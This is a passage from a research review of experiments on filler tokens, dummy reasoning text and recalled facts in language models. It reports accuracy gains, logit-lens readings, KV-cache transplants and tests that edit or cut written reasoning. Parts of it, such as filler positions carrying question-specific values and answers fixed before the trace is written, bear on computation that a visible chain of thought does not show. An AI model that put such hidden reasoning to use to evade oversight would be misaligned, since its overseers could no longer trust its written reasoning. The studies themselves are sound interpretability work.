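Filler can lower a score for reasons unrelated to reasoning. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 90.6% on multiplication with ten examples, but about zero when the filler contained animal names or fruits, because it abandoned the short answer format and produced very long outputs. When accuracy falls or fails to rise after filler, there may therefore still be a gain that the test cannot detect.

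Further checks on Opus 4.5 used the repeated word "pause" as filler. Prefilling it after the question raised multiplication accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, and deleting the prompt's explanation of the filler made no difference, in line with Greenblatt's controls. Accuracy was 82.0% when the model generated the pauses itself. Putting the same pauses before the question gave 73.4%, which is within the noise of the baseline. On nested arithmetic, pauses before the question gave 44.2%, against a baseline of 45.8%.

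Opus 4.5 had a compute gain of 10 or 11 points on these tasks, whereas the 2023 results showed none. Baherwani and colleagues describe the newer gains as small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems, so most of the benefit of writing before answering still counts as conditioning gain.

### Small models, and when the ability appears in training

The effect may not be confined to very large models. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with no examples in the prompts. As filler, they used spaces, line breaks, tabs, full stops, dashes and padding tokens. SmolLM2, the smallest model, gained up to 12.4 points. Jang and colleagues conclude that extra positions compensate for a lack of parameters.

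The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. With spaces as the filler, SmolLM2 rose from 40.6% to 44.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 65.0% to 67.5%. But Gemma 3 4B, the second-smallest model, lost accuracy at every length, and Qwen2.5-32B gained a quarter of a point at best. The 12.4-point gain is also the best result among many combinations of token and length, chosen on the same questions that measured the gain. Jang and colleagues scored each model by which option letter it ranked highest after "Answer:". A small model that gets 41% right with four options may struggle with the multiple-choice format as well as the questions, and the added spaces could conceivably help only with the format.

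Too much filler lowered scores. Llama scored 32.5% on MMLU after 2,048 spaces, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Filler also lowered scores sharply when it came after the word "Answer:", probably because a long run of spaces makes another space the most likely next token.

Their test of OLMo-2 13B, an open model, is more useful for this question because its developers published saved copies from throughout its training. During most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks before the answer lowered accuracy on a set of science questions. The line breaks began to help slightly only in the middle of the last stage of pretraining. After instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, they raised accuracy by about one point at every saved copy tested. So the model seems to develop the ability to use filler late in training, without being trained to use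 it. A one-point gain on 1,172 questions would be weak evidence by itself, but it recurred across the saved copies.

Attempts to train models directly to benefit from filler have mostly failed. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and let it choose its own filler. The model quickly settled on a few types of filler, and its accuracy without examples or filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. But filler hardly helped the trained model, which scored 73.6% on 10,000 problems with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler.

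Fine-tuning Qwen3-235B on filler written by Opus 4.5 didn't work either. The model learned to reproduce the sequences and improved at the task, but it improved just as much without filler. Baherwani and colleagues explain that whatever makes filler useful to Opus 4.5 happens in its internal vectors, and copying the tokens does not transfer it. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) reports that filler lowered the accuracy of a standard model trained with it. Goyal and colleagues succeeded with pause tokens, but they inserted them throughout pretraining.

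### Four tasks with a known intermediate value

Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to see what happens at the filler positions, which the accuracy figures above don't show. They used tasks with known intermediate values. Each prompt had five examples with filler, followed by a question, filler and the word "Answer:". Accuracy rose as the filler got longer, levelled off, and fell again at very long lengths. The table gives scores, in per cent, without filler and with filler of close to the best length.

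| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Two facts added | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| A letter of a recalled name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

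Before building the first task, Brauer and colleagues removed facts the model could not reliably recall individually, so its failures on that task are mostly failures to combine facts. The equations include irrelevant variables, and Kimi K2 got slightly easier ones.

DeepSeek's 3-point gain on two facts is a net figure, and filler changes many more answers than it suggests. The counting filler corrected the answers to 135 of 1,500 questions, so it must also have made about 90 right answers wrong.

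Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. On the first task, scrambling the numbers or letters lowered scores by about 10 points. Filler placed before the question did not improve scores on any task. Qwen3 480B, a third open model of similar size, improved a little on the letter task but not on addition.

Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its reasoning with an empty thinking block. Its accuracy rose from 39 to 48% on the two-fact questions and from 31 to 46% on the equations. They then had the model write the filler itself by showing it examples of filler followed directly by an answer and telling it not to reason in words. It followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts. In those attempts, it scored 28.7% on the equations without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after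 counting to 25. Excluding the other attempts could introduce the same kind of selection bias as with Opus 4.6, but only about 1% of attempts contained open reasoning, and the gain is close to the one with prefilled tokens, as expected.

### Reading the filler positions with a logit lens

The network's last step turns its final vector into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies that same step to vectors from earlier layers and other positions. This shows which tokens score highest for each vector before the network produces any.

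Brauer and colleagues used it on the task with two facts. For each question, they converted the model's vector at every layer of every filler position into scores, kept only the scores for numbers, and checked whether the top number matched one of the two facts or their sum. They then calculated, for each layer and position, the share of questions on which each value ranked first.

Among questions that DeepSeek answered correctly with ten dots, the first fact was easiest to read at the label "Filler:" just before the dots. It was the top number there for 79% of questions, at layer 50 of about 60. The second fact was clearest at one of the dots, one layer higher, where it was the top number for 58% of questions. The sum appeared where the answer begins, in the last few layers, and was the top number for 88%. For tungsten and carbon, we would expect to find 74 first, then 6, and then 80 right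 before the model answers.

When DeepSeek answered wrongly, it had typically recalled both facts but failed to add them. Brauer and colleagues checked this by pooling the readings from all filler positions. For wrong answers, both facts still appeared in the readings, but the sum usually didn't. The sum was among the ten strongest numbers for 54% of the questions DeepSeek answered correctly and 15% of those it answered incorrectly.

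The model's attention pattern fits this picture. Without filler, up to 16% of the attention from the answer position went to the question, and nearly all the rest went to the instructions and examples. With filler, the question's share at the same layer fell to 3 or 4%, while 13% went to the dots when there were 10 of them and 18% when there were 100. The dots attended to the question, so information moved from the question to the dots and then to the answer, instead of directly from the question to the answer.

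The lens can only detect values that a vector encodes in roughly the form the output layer reads, so it may miss some of the computation. The model also may not use every value that an experimenter can read at a dot.

### Moving filler states from one question to another

To test whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues transplanted part of the KV cache, the stored keys and values that later positions read, from a donor question to a target question with the same added number. For example, the donor could be Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128) and the target Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93 (42 + 93 = 135).

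1. Run the model on the donor question with 100 dots and save the keys and values at the dots, in every layer.
2. Run it on the target question, also with 100 dots.
3. Overwrite the target's keys and values at the dots with the donor's. Everything else, including the target's question, stays as it was.
4. Let the model predict the answer, and see how high 128 now ranks among all the tokens in its vocabulary.

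Swapping the dots between the two runs had a large effect. On the first task, it moved the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11. The visible tokens are the same in both runs, so the swap should have had no effect if the dots only gave the model room or time to compute.

| Task (DeepSeek V3) | Pairs | Rank of the donor's answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, 100 dots | 500 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
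| System of equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
| Two facts, first one differs, 50 dots | 405 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |
| Two facts, second one differs, 50 dots | 436 | 90 → 32 | 2.8% |

The last column gives the share of full swaps, in which the donor's answer becomes the model's top choice. This share is low partly because the model can still read the target's question and now has two conflicting sources. A full swap also requires the donor's answer to be one that the model could find. When the model had been right on the donor question and wrong on the target, full swaps rose to 22%.

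For the equations, the transplant changed the answer in 35% of pairs, mostly to a number that was neither question's answer. Such changes are poor evidence because any foreign material in the cache might cause them. The change in rank is better evidence, since disruption alone would not be expected to raise one particular number by more than 200 places.

Brauer and colleagues also used questions with two facts to test whether the answer depends on the filler positions where the logit lens can read each fact. They first transplanted only the 12 positions where the first fact was readable in at least 15% of questions. The donor's answer rose by 65 places, compared with 70 when they transplanted all the filler. Transplanting the other 41 positions raised it by only 12 places and never produced a full swap. Results for the second fact were similar: transplanting 16 positions raised the donor's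 answer by 49 places, compared with 58 for all the filler. The answer therefore depends largely on the values that the lens finds at the dots.

The transplant shows that the dots carry question-specific information to the answer. That information could plausibly account for the rise in accuracy from 31% to 61%, but none of these results measure how much of the rise comes from it. Once filler is present, DeepSeek routes information through it, so a transplant would disturb the answer even on questions that the model gets right without filler.

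### A single pass spread over many positions

The equations allow a comparison between filler and written reasoning because solving them takes a chain of steps. In the example, the model has to get from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and then 129. Brauer and colleagues traced where each number in the chain became readable in DeepSeek V3, over 500 questions in each of three conditions.

Without filler, the whole chain ran at the answer position within one forward pass. The early numbers appeared in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers.

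With 25 dots, the numbers appeared in the same order through the layers, but they were spread across the dots. The computation at the second dot did not continue from the final result at the first, because filler tokens allow more computation in parallel but don't add sequential steps.

With written reasoning, each number became readable just before the model wrote it down. When the model had to produce 158, the number 79 was already in the text, so each pass had only a short step to do.

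So filler seems to help DeepSeek with the computation it already attempts in one pass, by giving it more positions to work in. It is less clear why extra positions would nearly double accuracy on a sequential chain. The chain has only four steps, and about 60 layers are evidently enough for them, since the model solves 31% of the problems without filler. Extra positions may let it look up several variables in parallel, or store an intermediate value where it doesn't compete with others. Nobody has tested these ideas directly, and Brauer and colleagues caution that the comparison with written reasoning is visual and covers only one task.

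### A gain from filler that cannot see the question

Baherwani and colleagues obtained a result that seems hard to reconcile with the above. They blocked some of Qwen3-235B's attention connections while it did multiplication. In the most drastic version, the filler positions could attend to one another but not to anything before them, including the question, examples and instructions. The answer position could still attend to everything.

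A filler position with no access to the question cannot hold a partial product or any other information about the two numbers. If the model gained by working on the problem at those positions, blocking that access should have removed the gain.

| Setting | No filler | Filler | Filler blocked from all earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, no examples | 57.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| Counting, no examples, separate run | 41.8 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
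| Random numbers, ten examples | 64.3 | 66.4 | 68.4 |

The gain survived in every case. The baselines in the first two rows differ by 15 points on what appears to be the same task, and the reason is unclear. The measurements are also noisy. Four runs of counting filler with nothing blocked and no examples scored between 47.2% and 50.8%, so small differences between blocked and unblocked filler are not meaningful. But no row shows any sign that the gain depends on the filler having access to the question, and computation specific to the question cannot explain the gain in these settings.

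Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may instead change how the answer position distributes its attention, or that the shift in position itself has an effect. The filler might also work as a cue. In the first row's experiment, ten solved examples raised accuracy without filler from 57.3% to 70.3%. Many of the failures without examples must therefore come from something other than an inability to multiply, and a run of numbers before the answer could correct a few of them. With the examples, the same counting filler lowered accuracy slightly, to 67.9%, as one would expect if it had nothing left to add. But the cue explanation doesn't account for the gain from random numbers with ten examples.

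On another task, the same model's filler seemed to carry information about the question. When Qwen3-235B counted variables in a program, filler made of animal names helped it a lot and Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. Baherwani and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the averaged vectors at the filler positions. At layer 75 of 94, the probe was right 70% of the time for animal names and 55% for Fibonacci numbers, compared with 56% for a baseline without filler and 20% for guessing. As with the logit lens, this does not prove that the model used the information.

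They also tried activation patching, which replaces vectors in one run with vectors from another. They ran the model with Fibonacci filler, replaced the vectors at the filler positions in one layer with those from a run with animal names, and measured

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{Fibonacci}}}{A_{\text{animals}} - A_{\text{Fibonacci}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Recovery was above 0.9 for patches up to layer 30, fell to 0.54 at layer 50 and was slightly negative from layer 70. Baherwani and colleagues infer that the benefit arises in the early layers. But a patch at the very bottom is nearly the same as changing the words themselves, so high recovery there is almost guaranteed. The fall is more informative. By layer 70, whatever the animal names contribute has already passed to other positions, and replacing the filler vectors comes too late. Replacing the vector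 at a single position never helped much.

### How both results can hold

The two papers studied different models, tasks and prompts, so their results do not contradict each other. Brauer and colleagues showed that when DeepSeek V3 does addition or solves equations, the answer depends on question-specific values at the dots. Baherwani and colleagues showed that filler can raise Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication by a few points without such values. Filler can evidently help in more than one way, and how much each way contributes may vary with the model and the task.

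The size of the gains supports the same conclusion. Filler with no access to the question raised Qwen3-235B's score by about 3 to 7 points, whereas DeepSeek gained 30 points on the equations. A cue or a shift in position seems unlikely to produce a 30-point gain when the prompt already contains five solved examples.

Placing filler before the question is a cruder version of the same blocking test, because the filler then has no access to the question. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from it in their models, and Baherwani and colleagues found none beyond noise in Opus 4.5. This suggests that in those models, the gain from filler placed after the question depends on access to the question. This isn't proof, because moving the filler also puts the question right next to the answer, which would remove any benefit from the distance between them.

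A compute gain can include effects other than computation on the problem, since filler may also act as a cue or help by moving the answer to a later position. These effects may account for all of Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication. A cleaner estimate would subtract the score with blocked filler, rather than the score with no filler, from the score with normal filler. On DeepSeek's equations, this would show how much of the 30-point gain comes from computation at the dots, but neither group has run the blocking test there.

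## Recalling facts: a dummy trace compared with a list of recalled facts

On mathematics problems, the benefit of reading useful text is hard to separate from the benefit of extra serial computation. A question such as "Who is the author of this book?" has no steps to work out, because training either stored the answer in the model's weights or didn't. Yet reasoning improves answers to such questions. To find out why, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of meaningless text and recalled facts in one design.

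They used two sets of 1,000 questions and did not let the models search for answers. SimpleQA-Verified contains realistic trivia questions, 903 of which are labeled single-hop, meaning that one fact answers them. The other set uses four templates from EntityQuestions, which ask who makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book and who a person married. These questions have unambiguous answers that are hard to guess.

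Users can switch reasoning on or off in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B without changing the models' stored knowledge. All three models recalled more facts with reasoning on. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that the benefit was larger for SimpleQA-Verified questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning. It should be larger for those questions if it comes from breaking hard questions into parts, but there were few of them and the estimates were imprecise.

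### Eight conditions

They ran the controlled experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, in these conditions:

| Condition | Reasoning mode | What the model reads before it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Off | Nothing extra |
| Own reasoning | On | The trace it wrote |
| Repeated phrase | On | "Let me think." repeated to the length of that trace |
| Single phrase | On | "Let me think." once |
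| Facts as a trace | On | A list of facts taken from its own trace |
| Dummy for facts as a trace | On | "Let me think." repeated to the length of the list |
| Facts in the prompt | Off | The same list of facts, supplied as context |
| Dummy for facts in the prompt | Off | "There is no factual information in the context." repeated to the length of the list |

When dummy text replaces a trace, the model generates only the answer. The repeated phrase, like a row of dots, adds only width, although Gekhman and colleagues describe the extra tokens as a way around the depth limit of a single pass. Extra width may be enough for recall if it lets the network follow several associations in parallel.

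### Most of the single-attempt gain without any content

The repeated phrase raised pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

To get the conditioning gain, we also need pass@1 with the model's own reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues report it in a later analysis, as 27.9% and 56.9%. That analysis uses the same kind of data, 100 answers per question with reasoning on, but it covers only 975 and 961 of the questions. It leaves out any question for which no trace stated facts or no trace stated only correct ones. Since the model could have got anywhere from none to all of the missing questions right, its accuracy on the full sets lies within a range:

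| Per cent correct, one attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated phrase | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Own reasoning, reduced sets | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Own reasoning, full sets | 27.2 to 29.7 | 54.7 to 58.6 |
| Compute gain (points) | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| Conditioning gain, full sets (points) | 1.0 to 3.5 | −0.7 to 3.2 |

In the least favourable case, the repeated phrase produced about 60% of the benefit of reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified and 75% on EntityQuestions. With the figures from the reduced sets, the shares are 77% and 87%. Filler helped far less on the arithmetic tasks described earlier, where written reasoning added much more.

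### Separating computation from a preference for thinking mode

Part of the gain attributed to extra computation may instead come from training that favors thinking mode, because reasoning is turned off for the direct answer and on for the repeated phrase.

Comparing the repeated phrase with a single copy of it tests whether thinking mode alone explains the gain. Both conditions use thinking mode and the same phrase, which carries no information about the question, so they differ only in length. The repeated phrase did consistently better on both sets of questions, which is good evidence that thinking mode is not the whole explanation. The difference between the two conditions would be a cleaner measure of the gain from computation, but Gekhman and colleagues show it only as curves, so it is unclear how many of the 5.6 and 9.7 points come from the mode.

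The control also doesn't rule out other effects of length. Long traces probably go with hard questions in training, so a long block could prompt the model to answer differently even if it computes nothing useful there. Baherwani and colleagues concluded that some filler shifts a model's mode of behaviour instead of only adding hidden computation. They also found that filler helped Qwen3-235B multiply even when the filler tokens were blocked from attending to the question. Nobody has run that test on factual recall.

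One question asks what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 with reasoning off and after a single "Let me think.", but gave the correct year, 2018, after the repeated phrase. The model's own trace only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run, so it is plausible that extra computation made the difference. But the two answers are one year apart, and a single sample could easily have produced either.

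On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of dummy text grew, with small fluctuations, until the input reached 2,048 tokens, and then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Brauer and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with filler on other tasks. No length of dummy text matched the model's own reasoning over the full range of attempts, so Gekhman and colleagues looked to the content of that reasoning to explain the rest of its benefit.

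Independent results confirm that reasoning helps recall even when both conditions use thinking mode. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) compared models' normal reasoning with a condition that forced them to leave the thinking block empty. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 45.2% correctly with an empty block and 60.1% when it reasoned. Olmo-3-7B-Think rose from 41.4% to 55.1%, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose only from 11.8% to 12.7%. An empty block is unfamiliar input, which may exaggerate the gains. The comparison also had no filler condition, so these figures measure only the total benefit of reasoning.

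### A list of facts with the answer removed

In the traces, the model tended to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe a search. It rarely wrote derivations. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that writing down facts related to the question makes the answer easier for the model to produce, much as thinking about one concept makes related ones easier for people to recall. They call this factual priming.

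Testing it requires the facts without the answer, because otherwise the model could just copy. They prepared each list in three steps, using other calls to Gemini models:

1. Extract complete factual statements from the trace, leaving out plans, single names and interpretations of the question.
2. Remove statements that only repeat the question.
3. Remove statements that link the answer to the question. They ran this step once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had given, which could be different.

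The filter in step 3 keeps statements that mention the correct answer in another context, and seeing the right name there could help a model choose it. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that removes every statement containing the answer, including more general or more specific versions of it. With reasoning off, the strictly filtered facts helped less than the ordinary list but considerably more than dummy text, so copying a visible answer cannot account for the whole effect.

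Facts that pass even the strict filter can still hint at the answer. The model may have written some of them because it had already settled on the answer. If it had settled on a particular king, for instance, it might describe how he died, which could identify him without his name. Gekhman and colleagues say the filter worked extremely well but give no error rate. A stronger test would use only facts written before the answer first appeared in the trace.

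Some of the benefit of the lists could also come from giving the model a second attempt at the question. When a trace reached a wrong answer, the filter in step 3 deleted that conclusion, and the model then answered again from what was left.

With reasoning on or off, the lists of recalled facts did much better than dummy text of similar length, a comparison that controls for the extra computation from reading more tokens. Supplying the list with reasoning off recovered most of the benefit of reasoning in pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Using the list as the trace with reasoning on worked even better, and on EntityQuestions it matched the model's own reasoning, although the lists were much shorter than the model's own traces.

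### The tenth king of Nepal

Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, it listed ten kings and gave the correct answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev.

The filter then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king but kept the ones about the first nine. With this shortened list in the prompt and reasoning off, the model again answered Birendra. With dummy text in place of the list, it answered Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

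From the question alone, the model has to connect the number ten to a name, and few texts state that connection. After the list, it only has to name the king who followed Mahendra, the ninth. Text about Mahendra is likely to mention his son Birendra, so training should have made the connection between those two names much stronger.

This example is unusual, though, because the facts form a sequence and the answer is the next item. Listing them replaces the question with an easier one, which is close to working through steps. A fact about a novelist's childhood would not lead so directly to the title of a book. The comparison over 2,000 questions is therefore better evidence for factual priming than this example, which mainly illustrates how priming could work.

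Useful text does not have to look like a list of relevant facts, either. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers whatever the reasoning contained. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, while its traces grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average. The reasoning did not look consistently better, and the trained model often stated the correct answer sooner. The small increase in length can hardly explain the gain, but the training also changed the weights, so the model may have become better at recalling facts directly.

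### Why the measure changes the verdict

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that recalled facts account for the majority of the benefit of reasoning. Gekhman and Herzig (2026) likewise write in their blog post, *Thinking to recall*, that a short list of facts recovers most of the benefit. Yet in the single-attempt figures above, dummy text already gives most of it. These results are compatible with the conclusion about recalled facts because that conclusion rests on pass@k for values of $k$ up to 100.

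If the model answers question $q$ correctly with probability $p_q$, then over $Q$ questions

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left[1-(1-p_q)^k\right].$$

Pass@1 is the average probability of a correct answer. For large $k$, pass@$k$ is close to the share of questions that the model can answer at all, however rarely. Raising $p_q$ from 40% to 50% on one question improves pass@1 but has no visible effect on pass@100, because 100 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer either way. Raising it from 0.1% to 3% barely changes pass@1 but increases the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from about 10% to 95%.

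An invented example shows how far apart the verdicts can be. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard:

| Invented figures, per cent | Direct answer | Dummy text | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer, easy half | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of a correct answer, hard half | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| pass@1, all questions | 20.1 | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| pass@100, all questions | 54.8 | 69.7 | 97.6 |

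With one attempt, dummy text provides about 80% of the benefit. With 100 attempts, it provides about 35%, although the model and its answers are the same.

The real results may follow this pattern, with extra computation making fairly likely answers more likely and recalled facts helping the model produce answers it would otherwise rarely give. The paper reports results for high $k$ only as curves, which show the direction of the two gains but not their exact size. Dummy text clearly improved pass@k but remained below the model's own reasoning, and the fact lists recovered most of the difference between reasoning off and on.

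To summarise each curve in one number, Gekhman and colleagues average the relative improvement over all values of $k$ from 1 to $N=100$, giving each value a weight proportional to $k$:

$$\Omega(N)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N}k\cdot\dfrac{\text{pass@}k_{\text{on}}-\text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}{\text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}k}.$$

The weights add up to 5,050, so a single attempt (pass@1) counts for 1 part in 5,050, while values of $k$ above 50 make up three quarters of the total. They chose this weighting to find out which answers a model can reach at all, which is useful for someone who plans to train the model on its rare successes or to choose among many samples. For someone who gets only one answer, pass@1 is the relevant measure, and the content of the trace improved it little.

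High values of $k$ also make the score more sensitive to luck and grading errors. With 100 answers, a question counts as answered if just one is a lucky guess or a wrong answer that the automatic grader accepts. A model given 100 different traces probably produces more varied answers than one given the same phrase each time, so it has more chances to guess correctly or have a wrong answer accepted. The EntityQuestions answers are hard to guess, which limits the problem there, but a year is easier to guess.

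### False facts in the trace

Gekhman and colleagues checked whether traces containing false recalled facts more often end in wrong answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check every fact extracted from the 100 traces per question, and discarded traces that had no facts or that the search could not settle. They checked 20 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every fact in the trace was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

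Much of that difference could come from the questions, because a model that knows little about an obscure person will probably get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces containing false facts with traces containing only correct facts for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and dropped those on which both kinds were always right or always wrong. They then plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate with only correct facts. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, which they take as evidence that traces with false facts reach the correct answer less often even on the same question.

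A slope below 1 is limited evidence that false facts make a difference, because random error in the success rates on the horizontal axis also flattens the fitted line. Those rates can be based on as few as ten traces. The average gap within each question would be a more direct measure.

Even a clear gap within questions would be only a correlation, because nobody inserted or corrected a fact while keeping the rest of the trace fixed. A trace that starts from a wrong association may lead to both a false fact and a wrong answer. The influence could also run the other way, if the model settles on a wrong answer early and then makes up facts to support it. Changing one fact in a finished trace would separate these possibilities. (The same question arises when errors carry over from one turn of a conversation to the next.)

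The correlation may still be useful for picking answers. In a simulation that kept only traces that contained facts and whose facts were all correct, expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. If false facts cause wrong answers, they could also help explain why the model's own reasoning beats dummy text by so little in a single attempt (pass@1). Bad traces would cancel part of the benefit of good ones in pass@1, whereas one good trace is enough in pass@k.

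### Facts that a model stores but cannot produce

All of this assumes that models store facts they fail to produce when asked directly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested how common that is. They built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ran 13 models on it with and without reasoning, sampling eight answers to each question. The two papers share some authors, including Gekhman.

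A fact counts as stored if the model can supply it, without reasoning, after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It counts as known if the model can answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, one direction asks where the band first played and the other asks which band first played there. In each case, more than half of the sampled answers must be correct.

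By this definition, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% of them without reasoning and 11 to 12% with it. Reasoning let models trained for it recover 40 to 65% of the facts they stored but did not directly know, compared with less than 20% of those they had not stored. It also helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points on facts from the most-read ones.

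Calderon and colleagues considered whether reasoning only makes answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance. More variety could raise pass@k, but it should not make a model answer the same question correctly most of the time. In the models trained to reason, reasoning raised both the share of questions answered correctly at least once and the share answered correctly nearly every time, so variety alone does not explain their better recall. In the Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, which were only prompted to think step by step, reasoning made occasional successes more common but consistent ones less common. Training may explain this difference, but the models also differ in other ways.

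Calderon and Yona (2026) say in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that reasoning mainly helps a model reach facts it has already stored. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' results, but Calderon and Yona's study had no filler condition, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the extra computation and how much from the content of the reasoning.

However, the test for stored facts gives some support to factual priming. In this test, the model is given a passage of about 100 words that does not contain the answer, and it has to answer without reasoning. For facts GPT-5 could supply after such a passage, it answered direct questions without the passage only 82.9% of the time. Related text therefore seems to help the model recall some facts that it does not recall from the question alone. But the passage comes from Wikipedia, which the model has probably seen in training, so the model may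 be continuing a memorised article. The test also supplies the related text, whereas a model that writes its own list of facts has to find useful text itself.

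## Cutting, altering and swapping the written reasoning

Traces that contain false facts are more likely to end in wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues did not edit the traces to test whether the false facts caused the errors. Other researchers have made such edits. Substitution tests change what the text says but keep its length. If the model only needs the extra positions, a false sentence should work as well as a true one. Deletion tests are harder to interpret because they remove positions along with the words.

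### Edits to short traces in 2023

Lanham and colleagues, who found no gain from filler, ran three more tests on the same 175-billion-parameter model and the same eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces averaged only four sentences.

In the first test, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In the second, they had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, discarded everything after that sentence, and let the chat model continue from there. For both tests, they plotted how often the final answer stayed the same for each position of the cut or mistake, and reported the area above the curve. An area of 0 means the answer never changed, and 0.5 means it changed about half the time, averaged over positions.

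| Task | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy gain from the trace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The trace changed the model's immediate answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems in AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of school science questions at the bottom of the table.

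Mistakes changed more answers than cuts did on every task, as one would expect if the model uses the content of the sentences. But chance may explain part of the difference, because the model sampled a new continuation after each mistake, and a new continuation can reach a different answer even without a mistake. The effect of a mistake is clearer in one problem, where 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the edited sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the options. With the original trace, it had chosen the correct 7.2%.

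In the third test, a model that could not see the question paraphrased the beginning of each trace, and the chat model continued from there. On almost every task, accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit does not seem to depend on the exact phrasing.

A model can also rely on its written reasoning without gaining much from it. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest reliance scores in both tests, yet the reasoning improved accuracy by only one point.

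Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes and found that, on seven of the eight tasks, a trace changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. When the models added 2 to 16 numbers, the trace again mattered less for larger models, and it also mattered less for easier sums. An edit therefore has little effect when the model could have answered without the text.

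### Answers that are there before the reasoning

Reasoning models write far longer traces, but on easy questions much of that text also comes after the answer is available. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace by DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, or GPT-OSS 120B:

- A probe, here a small classifier that combines the model's internal vectors from all positions so far, predicts which option the model will eventually choose.
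- The model itself has to answer immediately.
- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the unfinished trace and reports which answer it has settled on, if any.

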